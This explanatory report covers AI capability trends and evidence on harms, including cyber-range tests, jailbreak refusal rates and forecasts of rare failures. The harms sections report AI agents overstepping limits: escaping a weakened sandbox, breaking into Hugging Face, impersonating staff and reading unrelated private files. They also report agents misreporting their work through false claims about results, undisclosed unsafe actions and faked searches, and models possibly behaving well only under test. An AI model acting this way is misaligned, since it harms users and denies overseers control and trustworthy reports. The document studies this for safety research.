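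In an earlier case, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, yet scored 150.0 against 137.6 five months later. At five points per doubling of task length, the gap corresponds to tasks more than five times as long. GPT-4.5 had still scored eight points more than the latest GPT-4o. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, but suggests that OpenAI had not applied reinforcement learning to it very effectively. The extra compute made GPT-4.5 a better predictor, but OpenAI gained more by training a smaller model to reason.

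### Gains that pre-training loss does not show

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models separates out the effect of that later training. The losses below measure how well each model, before reinforcement learning, predicts a sample of OpenAI's code, and the scores are AECI scores.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
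| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on capability.

Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, the public ECI, a measure of capability, rose by 27 points. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Capability scores did not speed up to the same degree, so a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain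 in capability. The test data also came from a single company's code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the way loss was measured partly explains the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

The broader record fits an explanation based on reasoning. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. Growth in the compute behind OpenAI's largest known runs had slowed by then, so a forecaster extrapolating from training compute alone would have expected progress to slow. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so in late 2025. This would make sense if each company had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning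 when its progress sped up. Others attribute the later acceleration to AI systems that help with research, and the timing alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Buying capability while the model runs

The most familiar form of inference scaling is the long chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers. An operator can also let a model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or have several agents work on parts of it in parallel.

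Repeated attempts are the easiest form of inference scaling to analyse. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. But a correct answer is only useful if a person or program can recognise it. Suppose a model is right once in a thousand attempts, and an automatic checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The first answer to pass will be right only 9% of the time, and further attempts don't improve that figure. This explains why inference scaling works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the result reliably.

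Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that these methods undermine training compute as a measure of how dangerous a model could be. The argument depends on an exchange rate. Studies by Andy Jones in 2021 and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI in 2023 suggested that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute. Ord takes a middle value:

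effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains 2.8 orders of magnitude. It performs like a model trained with about 10^27 FLOP, though its official total is still 10^24. With an exchange rate at the low end of the range, the same model would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and at the high end, one trained with 10^28.

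Under the rule, raising the example model's inference a hundredfold on an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2×10^16 FLOP and should match a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP. Training that larger model would take about 2.9×10^26 FLOP more than training the example model did, but each of its answers would then need only about 10^15 FLOP. The larger model therefore uses less compute overall after roughly 15 billion answers. ChatGPT's users sent that many messages about every six days in June 2025. A group that wants a few thousand excellent answers will never get near that number, so it would use far less compute by increasing inference than by training the larger model. Ord makes a similar point about the threat from someone who uses a very large inference multiplier on a small number of important tasks.

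Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra inference compute has no effect, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount may be unable to use most of it. Getting past a plateau takes research, which Ord thought in 2025 was moving very quickly. He pointed to OpenAI's o3, which had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. The rule of thumb therefore probably overstates what an outsider can get from an old model, and is more realistic for a developer that can retrain the model to reason at length.

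A developer can use extra inference compute to get better answers than a model would normally give, then train a new model to produce them directly. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It chose each move with a search that ran the current model thousands of times, and the next model learned to predict the results of the search. If the accounting rules include compute used to generate training data, as the European Commission's generally do, most of this compute counts toward the new model's total. Ord's objection therefore applies fully only to compute that users spend after release, which developers cannot know in advance.

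In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B on the same day, with the same number of parameters. One reasons at length and scored 144.8 on ECI, while the other answers directly and scored 139.0. The 5.8-point gap reflects differences in post-training as well as longer answers. Going from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models by a similar amount, 6.5 points, though much lower on the scale.

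Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against attributing recent gains mainly to rising spending on inference. Gains from that source would run out when users could no longer pay. A reader proposed testing the explanation by checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. Falling prices also make high inference budgets easier to sustain. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the money that pays for one attempt at a given level of performance will pay for about 170 two years later.

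### One developer at one date

When a single developer trains a small and a large model with the same methods, the large one usually performs better. For example, Meta released three Llama 3.1 models on the same day, trained with about 7×10^23, 6×10^24 and 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and they scored 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0 respectively. Defenders of compute can point to this pattern while accepting that algorithms improve, rival developers differ in skill, and users can buy extra performance.

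The pattern also holds for developers other than Meta. Epoch AI's list contains eleven families of open-weight models whose developer released several sizes on the same date and put the parameter count in the name. Comparing models within each family gives 41 pairs, and the larger model scores higher in 39 of them. In the two exceptions, from Llama 2 and Microsoft's phi-3, the difference is about one point or less. Parameter count is only a proxy for compute here, but developers seldom train a larger model on so much less data that it uses less compute than a smaller one.

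The 39 pairs overstate how reliably a larger training run produces a better model, because companies choose what to release and would probably not release a large model that was no better than a small one. Ord cites press reports from 2024 in which unnamed employees said that some models much larger than GPT-4 had perhaps not improved enough to be worth deploying. The pairs are also limited because most of the model families are from 2023 and 2024, before developers put so much effort into reinforcement learning. In a newer case, from July 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small scored 150.2 and the full-sized Inkling scored 148.7, a difference within the margin of error.

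A larger model's advantage over a smaller one can also be brief. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026. By the end of July, an updated V4 Flash, the lighter model of the same generation, had reached 154.4. The 90% intervals for the two scores do not overlap.

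## Whether more capable models cause more harm

A capable model causes harm only if someone misuses it or it takes a harmful step its user never asked for, and the victim's defences then fail. Harm could therefore change little through years of rising capability, or jump after a small gain. Most of the usable evidence comes from computer security, where testers can check whether an attack worked, and polls and public records give at least a rough count of real attacks.

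### What the strongest models can do to a network

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended network. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's end-to-end attack simulations, so the gains were not limited to one developer.

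The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route for the attacker, so a model had to discover its own way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design had gone through a security review.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute.

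Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. All the runs were on the same network, so they are much better evidence of how reliably the models can break into that network than of how many others they could break into.

The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. A real security team might have noticed an intruder during those five hours. The head start matters less for comparing the models if Sol had it too, because Sol still failed.

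The jump from never to always is larger than the change in the models' underlying skills. The security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave both models 226 separate hacking challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Disproportionate jumps like this are typical of tasks with many steps, such as network attacks.

GPT-6 Astra also has the highest training-compute estimate of any model, which fits the idea that scale brings dangerous abilities. But the institute compared finished models and did not vary compute alone, so its result can't show how much of the difference between Sol and Astra came from compute and how much from better methods.

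### Skill that most users can't reach

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version, has filters that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations generally have to apply for access, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. No measure of model size could distinguish the two products, because they share the same training compute and skills, yet a criminal with a Fable subscription can do much less with those skills.

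Safeguards can also improve as fast as skill does. OpenAI tested its models with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's rules, and found that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker asks for help with one of Irregular's challenges. Sol answers 41% of the time and can solve 15% of the challenges, so the attacker succeeds about 6% of the time. Astra can solve 38% of them but answers only 8.5% of the time, which lowers the attacker's success rate to about 3% and makes the more capable model safer by this calculation.

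The calculation doesn't hold for the worst attacks. Sol's chance of compromising Zero Energy was apparently close to zero, so even a low failure rate in Astra's safeguards adds a new danger. Attackers can also retry, and if each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the odds are better than even that at least one of eight attempts will succeed. OpenAI tries to prevent this by monitoring for high-risk accounts and applying stricter limits to them, but this only works while the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

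### Similar models that behave differently

Unlike misuse, accidents can happen when the user has no bad intentions. They depend on how the model tends to behave, and two closely related models differed greatly in one test. Anthropic placed its models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the test scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

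Mythos 5.2 did not lack the skill to get out. In Anthropic's test of 1,829 published software flaws, it rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Pogorelec said it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discoveries in Firefox. Bad behaviour fell by a factor of about 13 while ability rose. An average incident with Mythos 5.2 would have to do about 13 times as much damage as one with Mythos 5 for the expected harm per task to be the same.

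That comparison assumes that the models behave the same way in real use as in tests. Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real behaviour harder to predict. A model that stays within bounds only when it detects signs of a test would also score 3.1%. The improvement is probably partly real, since developers had good reason to train against a 39% failure rate, but its true size is unknown.

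OpenAI similarly describes its GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, Sol, and better at keeping to its authorised scope. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding points to independent tests in which Astra went beyond its scope. Both can be true, because Astra may exceed its scope less often than Sol but still do so in some tests.

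Such behaviour sometimes reaches real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff in October, but accessed no private data.

### Testing whether unsafe behaviour rises with capability

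Two models can't establish a trend. In May 2026, Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University published a broader test, *Agent Meltdowns*. They gave agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file, and arranged for something harmless to go wrong. For example, the file might be missing, or a website might refuse the request because it had received too many. Nobody tried to trick the agents or asked them for anything harmful.

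A "meltdown" is an unsafe response to such an error. The researchers defined 13 kinds, including reading unrelated private files, using administrator rights without permission, emailing strangers and making false claims about the result. A language model labelled each run and, in a check, agreed with human experts on the kind of behaviour 96.5% of the time.

Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The researchers labelled 406 successful runs without an error and found only one such behaviour, so the errors clearly triggered these behaviours. The count includes actions that the agent planned but never took, or tried and failed to complete, so 65% is not the rate of actual damage.

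In an early trial, an agent went far beyond its task. Asked to open a text file that didn't exist on a researcher's website, it found the researcher's account on the code-sharing site GitHub and read every text file there. One contained a well-known safety benchmark with requests for bioweapon instructions. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the OpenAI account running the agent, and campus security eventually became involved.

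To test the effect of capability, Jha and colleagues compared four generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and three sizes of GPT-5.4. Five of the 13 behaviours became more common at every step in both comparisons:

- searching the local computer
- probing websites for hidden or missing files
- reading local files outside the task
- getting round limits on access to a website
- weakening the security of a connection

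Five of the 13 behaviours rose at every step in both comparisons, and the other eight did not. Five is still far more than chance would produce. If the six models had fallen in a random order, any one behaviour would have risen at every step in both comparisons only once in 72 times, so the expected number among 13 is about 0.2. This comparison overstates the evidence because it treats the behaviours as independent, when an agent that searches a computer is also likely to read what it finds.

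The result makes sense because all five behaviours take technical skill and some inventiveness. A weak model that is blocked stops because it can't think of anything else to do. However, the evidence is thin. Every model except GPT-5 had only 84 runs with errors for each agent program, spread over seven kinds of error, and the researchers say this limits their support for a trend. All the models compared came from one company and are older than GPT-6 Astra.

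There was no clear trend in how often the models told the user about unsafe actions they had completed. GPT-5 disclosed about 74% of them, GPT-5.2 about 42%, and GPT-5.4 about 44%. Among the smaller versions of GPT-5.4, the smallest disclosed a slightly larger share than the full-sized model, and the middle one a slightly smaller share.

Circumstances mattered at least as much as the model. Meltdowns occurred in 92% of runs where a website refused repeated requests, but in only 11% of runs where a program lacked a component it needed. In a small trial with Claude Opus 4.8, a setting instructing the agent to persist until it reached its goal raised the number of unsafe behaviours from 39 to 52, with no change to the model's weights.

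Persistence also makes agents useful, so the problem is hard to remove with a simple step limit. Stopping every agent after five steps would have prevented half of the meltdowns but cut short 35% of the ordinary runs that succeeded. A 20-step limit would have interrupted only 4% of successful runs, but it would have prevented only 5% of meltdowns.

These results are compatible with the Mythos comparison. A more skilled model can find more ways around an obstacle, but its developer can still train it to stop when it meets one. Greater capability seems to increase some unsafe behaviours when nothing else changes, but developers change a great deal between releases.

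### What has happened to victims so far

Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls that Epoch AI and Ipsos ran in June and September 2026, after the launch of Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. An increase would be expected if greater capability quickly led to more harm.

Polls can miss a sizeable change in the number of victims. Suppose that each poll asked 1,000 people and that 10% reported an incident in June. The September figure would have to reach about 12.6% for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, so a rise of a fifth in the number of victims would usually go undetected. People also can't report data thefts they never learned about, and a poll of adults provides little information about attacks on companies.

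Counts of known attacks, however, have risen. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026, up to 17 November, in which the attackers used AI or credibly appear to have used it. The number in which AI carried out part or all of the attack, rather than only assisting a person, rose from 13 to 79. But the database counts published reports, and journalists and security firms now look harder for signs of AI. Only 57 of its 289 cases have coverage from at least two independent publishers.

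24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) gives a much larger estimate, an increase from 3,500 incidents a year to almost 10,000, which it attributes to "Rand Group". This is weak evidence, since the article is an investor site's summary of a social media post. Even if the estimate were right, it would not contradict the polls. Several thousand extra attacks, mostly on organisations, would not show up in a survey of the general public unless each one affected a great many people.

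### Defence, delay and missing reports

Defenders use the same models as attackers, and sometimes get them first. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, about 3.5 times the previous monthly record, after Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Much of that increase probably came from defenders searching for flaws. The Mozilla engineer said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, cites experts who expect established security controls to manage most of the threat from AI agents.

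Disclosing a flaw can help attackers find it, and users remain exposed until its owner issues a fix and they install it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Security firms already report more work. In *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026), researchers at Palo Alto Networks warn that security teams will need structural changes to handle the load.

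Delay alone could explain the flat polls, even if defenders had no effect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the month of the second poll, so the polls contain almost no information about the models that beat Zero Energy. Criminals also need time to build new tools into their operations. The owners of the strongest models block most of their requests, so the damage may arrive only when an open-weight model is as capable, because anyone can remove its safeguards.

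Official totals miss much of the harm because many victims don't report it. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes surveys in which few scam victims had told the federal government or local police, often because they didn't expect to get their money back. Under-reporting does not necessarily hide a trend, however. If the share of victims who report stays at one in ten, reports still double when crimes double. Under-reporting could conceal an increase only if victims had become less willing to report, or if new kinds of attack were harder to notice. Epoch AI's polls avoid part of the problem by asking people directly.

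Delay is the hardest of these explanations to dismiss and the easiest to check, because if it is correct, later polls will show a rise. Defence may also be preventing some harm, but neither the polls nor the attack counts show how much. Skill may also never have been the main constraint. More than half of American adults receive suspected scams every day, and most of these need no frontier model. Harm of that kind depends more on how many people use AI than on how capable the best model is.

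### Small models with one dangerous skill

General models tend to improve at many things together, so a general measure of capability gives some indication of their dangerous skills. Specialised biology models are an exception. They learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, and can predict a molecule's structure or the effect of changing part of a sequence.

Such models need little compute because they cover a narrow subject. They use no parameters on law or French grammar, and there is usually much less relevant biological data than text on the internet. Parameters and tokens, the two factors in the usual formula, are therefore both low. Even one of the largest, the Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025), has only 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The formula gives about 2.2×10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the estimate for GPT-6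 Astra.

The hazard of a biological model comes from its subject, because predictions that help researchers design a vaccine could also help someone make a disease more dangerous. The training data can therefore matter more than the amount of training compute. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, which hardly affects the FLOP count but could make a large difference to the risk. General capability tests also wouldn't detect the hazard, since a model that reads only DNA can't answer exam questions.

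A specialised model is only one part of a dangerous project. Its user also needs laboratory skills, equipment and materials, and has to understand what the predictions mean. Few people could therefore probably misuse one, even if a single person who did could cause very great harm. A general chatbot could help far more people with the other parts of such a project, which is one reason Anthropic's filters block biology requests.

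### Which links held

Capability closely tracked dangerous ability in computer security among general models, but not among specialised biology models. Within one company's models, the more capable ones showed more of some unsafe tendencies, but in Anthropic's models a change in training outweighed this effect. It is unresolved whether greater ability has led to more harm. Reported attacks involving AI more than doubled in 2026, but the share of Americans affected by cyber incidents did not measurably change over three months.

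Capability is thus a better guide to the worst harm someone could do with a general model than to how the model will behave in ordinary use. A regulator worried about rare, severe attacks has good reason to examine the most capable models first, but assessing the risk of accidents requires testing how each release of every model behaves.

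## How wide use multiplies harm

A model that rarely fails can still do a lot of harm if enough people use it. Developers can test a model thousands or perhaps millions of times before release, but users may run it billions of times. Estimating the harm from wide use therefore often means predicting failures too rare to show up in tests.

### Rate times exposure

Suppose each use of a model has the same probability p of causing a given harm. Over n uses:

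expected number of harms = p × n

chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The second formula, which also gives the odds of success over repeated attempts, subtracts from 1 the chance that every use goes well. It assumes that the uses are independent, like separate rolls of a die. The first formula holds either way. For a harm that happens once in a million uses, they give:

| Uses | Expected harms | Chance of at least one |
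|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically certain |

If a model fails once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests will probably see no failures, yet a billion uses would produce about 1,000. Passing all 10,000 tests would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), which could still mean as many as 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

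Real requests don't all carry the same risk. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that every request has the same one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, or that one request in a million goes wrong every time. Both produce about 1,000 failures in a billion ordinary uses, but in the second case anyone who finds the bad request can repeat it at will.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

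In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences between requests to predict failures that had not yet appeared in tests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, called the chance of a harmful answer the request's "elicitation probability". An ordinary test records only whether a request produced a harmful answer, while the elicitation probability measures how likely one was, even if none appeared.

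The team then studied how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of requests. Based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, they expected a tenfold increase in requests to shrink the exponent by the same factor each time, when the probability is written as a negative power of ten. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% have probabilities of at least 10^-6 and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the riskiest request in 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, the team fitted a line to the ten highest values instead of using two points.

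To check the forecasting method, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely two other Claude models, and the base version of each, were to reply with a particular sentence of harmful instructions. They then made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results from the larger sets.

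The new method's forecasts of the riskiest of 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, its average error was about 50-fold, compared with about 250-fold for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. The simpler method also underestimated the risk, the more dangerous kind of error, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

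Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. If request i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a harmful answer. When they used 1,000 requests to forecast the risk for deployments of up to 500,000 requests, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

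Other experiments involved no attacker. The team wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might give a customer-service model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of how it would act.

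The larger problem is that these tests differ from real use. The experiments extrapolated at most about a thousand-fold from test to deployment, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating a million-fold. The experiments also drew their test and deployment requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when they fail, and ordinary users keep finding new uses for a model.

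The single-sentence measure was a shortcut, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer can take thousands of samples per request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a method that needs fewer samples. They first showed how much testing a single answer can miss by giving five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests and generating 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

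They then altered the models' internal signals to make harmful answers common, and corrected for this by giving those answers less weight. An answer that the altered model writes 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a case. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. Estimates from one group of requests also predicted the worst risks in another, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large, so this hardly tested forecasting across scales.

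Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. In one case, an ordinary rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%. A failure rate measured on one set of phrasings may therefore be badly wrong for another.

The correction requires access to a model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without that access, looking for excessively long answers. Their method keeps the prompts that produce the most severe responses, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, four rounds reach 1-in-10,000 events, and the search can take as few as 200 queries. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real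 use, so multiplying them by a number of users would be meaningless.

### Checking forecasts against real use

A developer whose earlier model is in use can test the next one on real requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations between users and one GPT-5 model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. A grading model counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, the team repeated the count on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all, from August 2025 to March 2026.

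Predicted and actual rates correlated strongly across three releases (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Much of the correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

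The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2. Over a billion answers, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. They traced most of this error to technical differences between the simulation and the real service, which they believe they can largely fix.

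A more realistic simulation could still miss very rare events. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would average about ten of them daily.

The failure rate can also change while the model stays the same. In many categories, misbehaviour changed more from week to week under one model than it did when a new model replaced it. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during this time, so users' changing requests may explain only part of the variation. A rate measured on last month's traffic may not hold next month, especially if the model reaches new kinds of user.

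### People in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. The table gives the shares from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the number of people each would represent among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
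| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

ChatGPT actually had somewhat more than 800 million users. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reported over a million people a week for the first row. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them would count some people more than once.

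Small detection errors could greatly change these numbers. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who showed no such signs, it would add about 800,000 people to the count. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

Even accurate figures would measure only exposure and would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. Any service with 800 million users would have many suicidal people among them. Estimating harm would also require knowing how often the model responds badly and how often a bad response leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

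OpenAI's announcement gives only a change in the first of these. OpenAI estimates that an update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. If, for illustration, 1% of the 1.2 million people had been getting a bad response each week, the update would have cut their number from 12,000 to 4,200. With the same shares and the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI had by September 2026, 6,300 people would get a bad response each week. The number of users would have to grow almost threefold to cancel out the improvement.

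OpenAI also reported that the updated model met its standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. The company chose these conversations to be hard, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who judged the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is also uncertain.

A count of bad responses leaves out the people helped by good ones. Comparing similar people with and without access to a chatbot would be better evidence of its overall effect.

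### When failures arrive together

The formula for the chance of at least one harm assumes that failures are independent, but products that share a model can all fail for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure each year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have one in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never do. If all the companies rely on one model and have failures only when it fails, all 1,000 have one in about one year out of 100, and none do in the other years.

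Both cases average ten failures a year, so the first formula still works. With the shared model, the chance of at least one failure in a year falls from nearly 100% to 1%, but simultaneous failures can each do more damage. When one hospital's systems go down, ambulances can take patients to another, but not if every hospital has the same problem. The expected harm can therefore rise even though the expected number of failures stays the same.

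Insurers rely on claims arriving at different times, so they worry about one AI error affecting many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem because most deployments depend on three providers. In their worst case, an AI disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage costs the American economy several trillion dollars. They expect much of that loss to come from insurers withdrawing cover, as happened with terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several contributors to their report work for insurers or brokers that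 could sell such cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the government cover correlated losses too large for private insurers.

Stein points out that a single bad update to a model could change the behaviour of every agent built on it, including agents in finance or critical infrastructure. But Stein describes the risks of large-scale agent use as mostly theoretical so far.

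Researchers call reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the planting of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would. A company that switches to the best available model improves its own decisions, but it also starts making the same mistakes as other companies that use that model.

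Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A business that uses one model to check another would therefore miss many shared mistakes, and upgrading both models might not help.

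The same team simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview.

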